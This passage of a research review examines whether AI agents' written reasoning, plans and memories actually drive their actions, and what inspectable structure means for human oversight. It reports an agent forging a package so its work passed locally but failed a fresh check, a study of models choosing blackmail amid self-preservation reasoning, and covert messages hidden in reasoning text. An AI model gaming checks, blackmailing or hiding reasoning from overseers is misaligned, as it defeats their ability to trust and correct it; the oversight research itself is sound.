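A single rerun is weak evidence because a language model's output varies between runs. If the agent books A in 5 of 100 runs with the original plan and in 80 of 100 with the edited one, the edit raised the probability of A by about 0.75. The engineer should also try an edit that keeps the meaning, such as replacing "fastest" with "quickest", which should not affect the booking. If the user's own message asked for a fast trip, the agent is arguably right to book B despite the edited plan, so the test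 is most informative when the edited information appears only in the plan.

Deleting a plan to test whether it drives an agent's actions also changes more than the plan's content. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) replays an agent's run with and without its plan, and notes that removing the plan shortens the history and shifts everything after it. To isolate the effect of the content, engineers would also need to try replacing the plan with filler of the same length and with a shuffled version of the plan. Later replies may repeat parts of the plan, so deleting the original can leave copies behind.

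Clumsy edits can make text look less important than it is. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Replacing sentences in the model's reasoning with handwritten ones had little effect on how often it did either, and the model often ignored or quickly overwrote the new sentences. Replacements the model generated at the same point had much larger effects, and for some sentences they eliminated the behaviour. Sentences about self-preservation had little influence under either method, although an overseer would probably find them the most alarming.

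### What the early experiments found

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied several such tests to a model with 175 billion parameters. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, and the model continued from the changed figure to 6%. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%, which shows that the text drove the answer in this case.

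On other questions, the reasoning hardly mattered. The researchers cut it off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest science set right with or without reasoning.

Written reasoning can also affect a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, but algebra was the only set where the answers depended more on the reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no benefit, and paraphrasing it did little harm, so the benefit of reasoning seemed to come from its meaning.

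Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. The same pattern held for addition problems, where reasoning also had less effect on easier sums.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, then tried to make models depend more on their written steps. Their method resembles factored cognition. To find out whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, a model first writes subquestions, such as how many members each band had. Separate calls answer these without receiving the original question, and a final call combines the answers. The researchers compared this with ordinary reasoning and with subquestions that the model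 answered in a single call:

| Method | Correct answers | Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 |
| Subquestions, one call | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 |
| Subquestions, separate calls | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 |

Higher sensitivity means the final answer depends more on the text. A bias might be a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, which can sway the model without appearing in its reasoning.

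Writing subquestions alone made the model respond much more to inserted mistakes, but it didn't protect against biased prompts. Separate calls did, probably because a call that only has to count the members of Guster never receives the user's suggestion. Likewise, the travel agent's chooser couldn't favour an airline if its prompt left out the remark about the loyalty card. Accuracy with separate calls was 4.2 percentage points lower than with ordinary reasoning, but still slightly higher than with no reasoning (79.7%).

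The early evidence on agents was less encouraging. ReAct's prompt contains worked examples in which thoughts alternate with actions. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, altered these examples for a text game in which an agent finds and moves household objects. In one version, they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that contained nothing about the task. In another, they kept the thoughts but took both examples from a different type of task:

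| Model | Success with original examples | With empty thoughts | With examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 30% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 41% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 30% | 6.6% |

Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's performance came from the similarity between the examples and the task, and that the content of the thoughts mattered little. This fits their results for the three GPT models better than their results for Claude, whose success rate fell by almost half with empty thoughts, although they tested Claude on only 60 tasks. They edited the examples but not the thoughts the agent wrote as it played, so they didn't directly test whether those thoughts drove its actions. But they found that GPT-3.5 Instruct followed 40% of its thoughts with an action the game didn't allow.

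### Swapping one history's reasoning for another's

More recent studies use models trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that these models often leave out things that influenced their answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued the same year that reasoning can be informative without being fully faithful. The two claims are compatible, because written reasoning can drive an action and still omit one of the reasons for it.

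Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this in a small file system. An agent must archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. Sometimes a background process reverses a file's lock, and a message names the changed file but doesn't say whether it is now locked. The agent must work that out from the history, which stays in its prompt. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%.

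The researchers then made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning, the model never moved the locked file. When they gave it reasoning written for the unlocked history, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as when the file really was unlocked (45 pairs). The prompt always included the true state of the lock, but this made almost no difference to which files the model moved.

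This is strong evidence that the text drove the action, but the action didn't depend on every sentence. Editing only the statements about the lock changed the move in just one pair. The move seems to have followed the conclusion of the reasoning. So if the travel agent has already written "so I will book trip B", a user who changes the budget a few lines above may see no effect.

Giving the model correct facts was not enough either. On another set of saved histories, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts without reasoning and in 6% with its own reasoning. An accurate table of every file's lock, placed just before the command, lowered the rate only to 32%.

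A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, responded to the swap in much the same way when the lock had never changed. But when the background process had reversed the lock once, swapping the reasoning had little effect. The model moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs with swapped reasoning and in 7 with its own. Both models are small and the task is a toy one, so the effects may differ in size in leading systems.

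In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on an action. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with a key and a locked door, interrupted its reasoning at many points, and forced it to choose a direction. Its preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text explicitly announced a choice, the preference had nearly always settled first, usually hundreds of tokens earlier.

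The earlier text still affected the choice. When the researchers transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another, the forced choice followed the transplanted text. An overseer who wants to know what produced a choice should therefore look at text well before the sentence that states it. But knowing what the model had recognised would not always be enough to explain its choice. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported in a separate query that the way was blocked.

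### Plans that match what the agent would do anyway

Coding agents often receive a plan from their developers. A standard one for fixing a bug has four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which four models worked under eight versions of this plan. They scored how well each run complied:

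compliance = (coverage × order × restraint)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned steps that the agent took, and order is the share that it took in the right sequence. Restraint falls below 1 if the agent takes kinds of steps that aren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order of 0.5 and a restraint of 1, so its compliance is 0.25^(1/3), or about 0.63.

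A high score doesn't show that the plan caused the model's actions. When the researchers removed the plan, Devstral-small still went through the four steps in most runs, presumably because it had learned them in training. When they removed only the reproducing test from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote one anyway. When they moved the test to after the patch, Devstral-small still wrote it first, while DeepSeek-V3 often wrote the patch first, as instructed.

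DeepSeek-R1's behaviour resembled the last row of the travel agent's table. With the reproduction step removed from its plan, it produced badly formatted commands in 349 cases and often ended its run early. Removing the step clearly affected its behaviour, but the shorter plan contained no instruction to produce malformed commands.

Repeating a plan can increase its influence on the agent. Reinserting the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. This suggests that part of the problem is that the original instructions lose influence as the history grows longer.

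Plans that agents write for themselves need similar scrutiny. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) provides a guide for scoring a plan's quality separately from how faithfully the agent carried it out. A step counts as complete only if actions or observations support it, so it isn't enough for the agent to write "I have checked the price". The guide can detect when an agent abandons its plan, but only editing the plan can show whether an agent that follows it would have acted the same way without it.

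### Memories an agent retrieves but doesn't use

A correct answer doesn't show that an agent used the memory in its log. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the answer may have come from a different memory or from the model's general knowledge. The paper therefore compares how the agent behaves with a memory, without it, and with an altered version of it.

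Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran interventions of this kind on four agent designs that learn from experience by storing text (*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*). Some of this text records earlier successes in full, including each action and its result. The rest gives short lessons that a model drew from such records.

Agents usually performed much worse when researchers replaced the full records with records of unrelated tasks. The lessons had much less effect. One lesson was to look up a person's exact name when search results were ambiguous. When the researchers replaced lessons like this with strings of symbols or irrelevant remarks, such as that literature contains various genres, the agents did about as well as before on most tasks.

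One of the designs, ReasoningBank, stores only lessons. Removing them lowered its success on all four types of web task, but replacing them with nonsense made little difference. Apparently, any block of text in that place helped. Larger models performed better overall but were no more sensitive to the lessons' content.

An overseer who corrects a mistaken lesson may therefore change the log without changing what the agent does. Many lessons were too vague to guide the agent, which partly explains the result, and a specific memory, such as a customer's shoe size, might have more influence. Zhao and colleagues relied mainly on success rates, which would miss cases where an agent acted differently but still succeeded.

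Outdated notes can have too much influence on an agent's actions. In the file-system experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 cases in which an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then announced a change that locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with its notes in the prompt, compared with 10 without them. When it reasoned before the command, with the notes still in the prompt, it moved the file in 21 cases. A reviewer who read the earlier note would have found a statement that was true when it was written.

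### When the text has to carry the work

Whether written steps drive an action depends partly on how much the model can compute without them. A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Within a pass, a calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence. Later passes can use the internal results of earlier ones, but only in layers after the one that produced them, so the limit still applies. Writing a token gets around the limit because the token enters the next pass at the first layer. Mouseli and Moayedi draw on theoretical work showing that models can carry out longer serial calculations by writing intermediate tokens.

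As a simplified example, suppose a model has 40 layers, each layer can complete one step, and a task needs 100 steps that each depend on the one before. The model then needs

passes ≥ 100 / 40 = 2.5

or at least three passes, so it has to write down at least two intermediate results. If an engineer changes one of these, the final answer should change too. A task that needs 20 steps fits into one pass, and the model can write anything or nothing beforehand without affecting the result.

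Written steps help overseers more on hard tasks than on easy ones. An agent planning a complicated fraud would probably have to write down much of the plan, but choosing a flight because of a loyalty card takes so little calculation that a travel agent could do it in one pass and then write "fastest within budget". The school science questions on which Lanham and colleagues found that written reasoning had little effect on answers were probably easy for the models. As models improve, more tasks will become easy for them, which may be why the larger models in that study relied less on their written reasoning.

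Even on a hard task, the model only has to write down what the calculation needs. It doesn't have to explain why it is pursuing a goal or use words that a person would interpret correctly. The text may also carry the covert messages that Herd warned about.

### Agents that exchange vectors

The limit on serial calculation forces a model to write text only if text is the sole way back to the first layer. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, removed that restriction. In their system, LatentMAS, a model takes the vector h from its last layer, converts it into a suitable input vector e, and feeds it back into the first layer:

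e = h · W

The matrix W comes from the model's existing weights, so the method needs no further training. An agent repeats this step up to 80 times without writing any text. It then passes its stored internal state, which includes these vectors and everything it received, to the next agent. Only the last agent produces text.

Zou and colleagues compared this with text-based teams and single models on nine benchmarks. They arranged the teams either as a sequence of planner, critic, refiner and solver, or as specialists who report to a summariser:

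| Average result for LatentMAS | Sequence | Specialists and summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain over a single model | 14.6% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy gain over a text-based team | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Speed compared with a text-based team | 4 times | 4.3 times |
| Reduction in tokens compared with a text-based team | 70.8% | 83.7% |

Most of the accuracy gain over a single model came from using a team rather than from exchanging vectors. On one set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 81.1% alone, 92.3% in a text-based team and 93.8% in a vector-based one. The main reasons to use vectors are therefore speed and cost, which matter a great deal to a company that runs millions of requests. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) describes vector exchange as a broader research direction that includes communication between different model families.

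If the Lisbon travel agent worked like this, its log would contain the user's request, several large arrays of numbers and the final booking. Nobody could find "budget 500" in the arrays and change it to 450. An engineer could still delete the planner's output to test whether it affected the booking, but the test wouldn't show what the output had contributed. Zou and colleagues have added a "debug mode" that converts the arrays into readable text. Engineers would have to test whether that text is accurate, because the next agent uses the arrays and not the text.

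### Several roles in one model

Developers can also get rid of the messages by putting all the roles into one model. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Minds*, describe a system called MoRe that starts with seven roles, including mathematician, doctor and skeptic. It represents each role as a vector that pushes the model's internal activity in a particular direction. Training then adjusts these vectors, along with others that begin as mixtures of them. For each question, a router selects a few vectors and combines them:

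v = Σ w(n) · e(n)

Here e(n) is one of the selected vectors and w(n) is its weight. MoRe adds the combined vector v at the model's middle layer, and the model then answers in a single turn.

MoRe raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on five sets of questions from 65.9% to 69.3%, matching the best of four text-based teams. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 71.5%, above the unmodified model's 69.7% but below the best team's 72.4%. Zeng and colleagues report that MoRe used about a twentieth as many tokens as the teams.

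A log of MoRe could show router weights of 0.6 for "mathematician" and 0.4 for "skeptic", followed by one answer. It would contain no written exchange between the two, because they are vectors and produce no text of their own. An engineer could set the skeptic's weight to zero and see whether the answer changed. But the name describes only where the vector started before training, so a weight of 0.4 doesn't mean that the model checked any of its work.

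## What modular structure costs in capability

The speed of LatentMAS gives companies a reason to give up readable messages between agents. They have a similar reason to drop any structure that makes a system slower or less capable, so the size of the loss in speed or capability affects whether overseers will have anything to inspect.

### Why structure might hold a system back

The best-known argument against building in structure is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton. Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computing power eventually outperform others "by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who want results sooner build in their own knowledge of the problem, which helps until a simpler method with much more computation overtakes it. In chess, for example, programs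 that relied on human knowledge lost to brute-force search on specialised hardware (Econlib, *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*). Dividing an agent into a memory, a planner and a checker likewise builds in a theory of how thinking works.

A narrow interface makes a module easier to check, but it can discard information that later modules need. Suppose the Lisbon traveller mentions a bad knee. If the planner passes on only prices and travel times, the chooser can't take legroom into account. The developers could fix this by sending the whole conversation with every call, but that is how the remark about the loyalty card reached the chooser without appearing in the log.

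Errors can also compound. If a task needs n modules, each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, then

P(all right) = p^n

If a system needs all five of its modules to be right, and each is right 95% of the time with independent errors, the system is right only 0.95^5, or 77%, of the time. With ten modules, the figure falls to 60%. For five modules, it can range from 75%, if their errors never coincide, to 95%, if they all fail on the same difficult requests. An undivided network can also go wrong at any stage, but training on the final answer adjusts its later layers to compensate for the usual mistakes of earlier ones.

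Defenders of modules reply that the formula leaves out checking. Suppose a checker catches four out of five errors and the module then corrects them. Each module's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and all five are right 95% of the time. A checker prone to the same mistakes as the modules would do much worse. If three of the five modules are instead ordinary programs that never err, such as a calculator or a price comparison, the other two are both right 90% of the time (0.95^2) even without a checker. A system can also store a skill that works and reuse it, so an engineer who corrects the skill once improves every later task that uses it.

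### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc is the longest-running test of the approach that Sutton criticised. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing it down as logical statements. Lenat (1995) gave the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias seldom state such facts because readers already know them.

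Lenat expected that once this work had given Cyc enough knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading ordinary text and running its own scientific experiments. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is less than seven dollars per assertion, so the price of writing down each fact was not the main obstacle. Cyc accumulated many times the knowledge Lenat had asked for, but it never learned much on its own.

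Cyc found some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described it as ready for commercial work after 31 years. But the abstract of Liu's *Cyc* says there is still no evidence of general intelligence and that the company's secrecy made matters worse. That secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell exactly why the project fell short.

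Language models later learned much of this common sense from text, without anyone encoding it by hand. That is strong evidence for Sutton's view of hand-written knowledge. It is weaker evidence against modules, because a module's contents can also be learned. In a language-model agent, for example, a person chose the label "planner", but the planner's contents came from training. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus doesn't expect Cyc to replace language models, but he argues that machines still need some way to represent common sense and reason about it.

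### When several agents beat one

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of single agents and teams of agents. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every design had the same tools and prompts and a matched limit on total work. One design was a single agent, and the other four were teams. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that assigned and checked the work, agents in decentralised teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams did some of both.

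The results below are averages over the models. The percentages in brackets and in the last column are changes relative to the single agent's score:

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+81%) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9%) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (+6%) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (+2%) | −19% |
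| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2%) | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39%) | −70% |

The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read the regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. Crafting tasks don't divide this way. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six stones into a grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, had another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and left the only necessary work to the third. Each message also condensed what its sender knew, whereas a single agent keeps its whole history in view.

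Teams did about as well as single agents on average across all six tasks (a change of −0.3%), but used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to reach the same performance. The two smallest differences in the table, on command-line tasks and software repair, mean little because each combination attempted only 20 of those tasks.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised ones only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from the agents' records, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. For example, independent teams failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%. A central checker probably helps, but it doesn't cut the number of failures by three quarters.

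Their statistical model suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since the model explains a little over a third of the variation in results, and the office tasks are an exception. Still, it gives developers a reason to try a single agent first as AI models get better.

### Elaborate and minimal scaffolds

Even a single agent needs a program, called a scaffold or harness, to supply the model's prompts and tools, run its loop, and trim its history when the history gets too long. Scaffolds range from about a hundred lines of code to large commercial products, so researchers can run the same model in different scaffolds to see what the added structure does.

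In older comparisons, models did better with elaborate scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, using both a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent and their developers' own scaffolds. The developer's scaffold added 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. The test settings weren't fully matched, so these results only suggest that the advantage of developers' scaffolds is shrinking.

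A difference of a few points can also be chance. *Position* (2026) cites practitioners who saw swings of 4 to 10 points when they changed the scaffold around Claude Opus 4.5. But rerunning the same agent can change its score on this benchmark by up to 6 points. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore compared score differences with the variation between reruns. They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in mini-SWE-agent, which has a single command-line tool, and in two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode.

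On the 45 hardest problems, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as an identical rerun. Switching models changed 26%. Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 problems in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On a larger set of easier problems, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

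Some pairings of scaffold and model did produce large effects. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest problems, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. Cost varied more than ability. With some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with another it cost three to four times as much.

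Two other software tests gave similar results. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both solved 75.5% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 73.6% and 69.8% in their own developers' scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 problems. The choice of problem explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Two of the models solved at least 95% of the problems in every scaffold, which left little room for differences. The success rate of the weakest model, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6% across scaffolds.

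METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of a human expert's work) that the model completes half the time. Its two usual scaffolds are a simple ReAct loop and Triframe, in which an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several actors propose actions and several raters choose one. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these with commercial scaffolds. When METR resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither scaffold had a clear advantage. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, though that difference wasn't statistically significant either. Codex is a simpler loop than Triframe, so the second comparison doesn't support the idea that simple scaffolds are always at least as good as complex ones.

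METR also saw a written plan hurt performance. Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. METR thinks the model may have been reluctant to uncheck finished items on a list.

The main evidence that modular structure can improve capability comes from general research questions. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared a ReAct loop with two more structured designs, one with a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that wrote a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct, excluding runs affected by a software fault. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst designs was only 6 points. After a tool failed, the structured designs recovered in 57% and 51% of runs, compared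 with 38% for ReAct.

ReAct used a web browser while the other two designs used a search tool, so some of the 28-point gap may be due to the tools rather than to planners or raters. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and a separate planning step may have replaced thinking that these models would normally do on their own. The two structured designs used the same tools, and how they compared depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 22.6% of the easier questions correctly when it had to write the whole plan first, clearly fewer than with the planner, actor and rater.

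### What the strongest systems consist of

The leading coding agents of late 2026 run a large end-to-end model in a comparatively simple loop. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the problems in Claude Code, Kimi K3 solved 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% in Codex.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. In all of them, a loop alternates between calling the model and carrying out the action it chooses. Developers have added tools, memory, permissions and ways to start further agents around this loop. Claude Code has 43 tools, and its agents can start other agents to search code or plan. Codex can carry memories from one session to the next. Nine of the eleven load skills from written files. All eleven find code with text search and similar methods rather than by comparing vectors,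 so a reviewer can read both the query and the result.

These parts are modules in the engineering sense, and some of them clearly help. In an experiment described by Barbaste and colleagues, a program automatically revised an agent's scaffold, starting from only a command line. New tools, long-term memory and the code connecting them to the model improved the agent, but changes to the system prompt alone did not. In these agents, however, the structure is mostly outside the model. Between actions, a single network interprets the problem, weighs the options and decides what to do, and it can also decide whether to start a helper.

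Marcus sees such products as proof of his case for neurosymbolic AI. A leak of Claude Code's source revealed a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nested conditions. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus compares this to classical symbolic AI and writes that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

The label is reasonable, because Claude Code combines a neural network with explicit rules, and every coding agent relies on exact symbolic tools such as compilers and tests. His explanation of its success is less convincing, because the same models do about as well in mini-SWE-agent, which has none of those 486 branches. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the leap in AI programming to November 2025 and gives particular credit to Claude Code together with Opus 4.5, the model Anthropic released that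 month. This suggests that agents need some symbolic tools, but that most of the recent gains in coding, beyond what a command line provides, have come from better models.

Symbolic code doesn't automatically help an overseer either. Marcus himself calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess", and a file with 12 levels of nesting may be as hard to review as XCON's rules were.

Structure around a model can help an overseer without reducing the model's score. Dan and colleagues blocked all network access during the test except the connection to the model, then applied each agent's changes to a fresh copy of the software before grading them. Some agents that couldn't download a package had forged one outside the code they submitted, so their work passed in their own workspaces but failed in the fresh copy. Catching this didn't require understanding the models' reasoning, and Opus 5 solved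 99.4% of the problems under the same restrictions. However, all of these problems could be solved offline, whereas an agent that books travel needs network access.

### Which costs shrink with scale

The systems in earlier sections paid very different prices for their structure. The tests differ, so the changes in score are not directly comparable:

| System | Structure imposed | Change in score | Change in inspectability |
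|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners | Four experts with assigned roles | No measured loss | Shows which expert handled each word, but not how |
| Neural module network | Restricted *count*, hidden words, earlier training | −2.5 points | Faithfulness up from 0.11 to 0.47, out of 0.89 |
| Team of agents | Text messages instead of vectors | Vectors scored 2.8% to 4.6% higher | People can read and edit the messages |
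| Question answering | Separate calls for subquestions | −4.2 points | Answers depend more on the written steps |
| Smaller version of Steerling | Concepts only, no residual | About −5 points | Every prediction passes through the concepts |
| CaMeL | Planning kept apart from reading | −7 points | A readable program and policies control every action |
| Bird classifier | 22 concepts, without 500 unlabelled activations | −25.7 points | Every answer traces back to 22 visible scores |
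| Weight-sparse transformer | About one weight in a thousand left nonzero | Same ability for 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Circuits about 16 times smaller |

Some of these losses should shrink as models improve. Part of CaMeL's loss probably comes from planning models that write faulty programs, and better models will write fewer. Errors should also compound less. If each of five modules is right 99% of the time instead of 95%, all five are right 95% of the time instead of 77%. But people tend to give better systems longer tasks, and even at 99% reliability per step, the chance of getting fifty unchecked steps all right is only 61%.

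A better model can't remove a cost that comes from missing information. If two bird species match on all 22 attributes, accurate concept scores can't tell them apart, however large the network that produces them. CaMeL has a similar limit. If a user asks it to do whatever Ana's latest email requests, the planning model can't write the program in advance, because CaMeL is designed to keep the email from it. Larger models probably won't remove the weight-sparse transformer's handicap either, since its developers doubt that such networks will ever match the best ones.

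A developer might accept a small loss in capability that doesn't grow with scale, like the loss from Guide Labs' concept module with a residual, especially if customers or regulators ask for readable concepts.

Splitting work among agents may become less worthwhile as models improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes choosing a scaffold for each new model using a small set of practice tasks, which suggests that no design has a lasting advantage. A team of agents that doubles a weak agent's score can add at most five percentage points when a stronger agent succeeds 95% of the time by itself, and the team's owner still pays for every message.

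## Whether people find faults faster in modular systems

Readable messages and named modules are worth their drawbacks if they help people catch faults, but few researchers have tested this with people. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) ran an early test on a neural module network in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*.

### Clearer steps, but not clearly better predictions

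Hu and colleagues compared two networks that answer questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects, such as whether any spheres are to the left of a small grey block. Their own network, Stack-NMN, selects a module such as *find* or *compare* at each step. The other, MAC, which is not modular, repeats the same general-purpose step twelve times. Both can show which words and parts of the picture had the most weight at each step, but only Stack-NMN's steps have names.

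The researchers trained one version of Stack-NMN on "expert layouts", which give the right sequence of modules for each question, and another on answers alone. In one test, people saw the steps and the final answer and rated how clear the process was. In the other, the researchers hid the answer, and people predicted from the steps whether the network had answered correctly. Half the examples were failures, so guessing would score 50%.

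| Network | Clarity, out of 4 | People's correct predictions | Network's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, answers alone | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. Only the version trained on answers alone has an interval that excludes 50%, so it is the only network for which people clearly did better than guessing. That doesn't prove that they did better than with MAC. The difference between the two is 6 points, with a margin of

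√(6.7² + 6.9²) ≈ 9.6 points

so the true difference could be anything from about 4 points in MAC's favour to about 16 in Stack-NMN's. Margins this wide imply roughly 200 judgements per network, and reliably detecting a six-point difference would take about a thousand. The study leaves open whether modules help a great deal or not at all.

The version that people found clearest had the lowest score for prediction. Hu and colleagues suspect that training on expert layouts taught the network to display the steps a person would expect, even when it was solving the problem another way. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, its steps would be plausible but not faithful. This version also made half as many mistakes as the other Stack-NMN, and the remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot. The 8-point gap between the two versions is within the margin of error, so it may be due to chance.

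### When people correct the concepts

Corrections to a concept bottleneck model work well when a program copies them from a dataset's true labels. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), such corrections raised accuracy on bird photographs from 76.5% to 83.2%. People don't have the true labels to copy, and they may not know which concepts affect the model's predictions.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues asked twelve people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten photographs each. They got a second opinion from a model that diagnosed 70% of the photographs correctly. They could see the model's scores for concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and change any score with a slider. Seven participants made 93 changes, only 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. Those who used the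 sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the others.

The same researchers had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. Some players saw only the advice, which is all an end-to-end network would normally show them. Players who also saw the concepts moved more accurately, scoring 91.0% compared with 84.6% when the model was accurate, and 81.4% compared with 78.1% when the researchers had deliberately made it less accurate. This is the best evidence here that a modular display helps people, though the result was barely statistically significant.

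Changing the concepts brought no significant further gain. With the less accurate model, players who used the sliders did better than those who had sliders but didn't use them (84.3% versus 75.7%). But players chose whether to use them, so the difference could reflect skill or interest.

People's changes often made the concept scores more accurate without improving the model's advice. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models give weight to different concepts. For example, a doctor might correct the score for "scale" in a model whose diagnosis hardly depends on it. Players who used the sliders also agreed with the model more often, including some who would have done better to ignore it.

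### Reasoning that reads well

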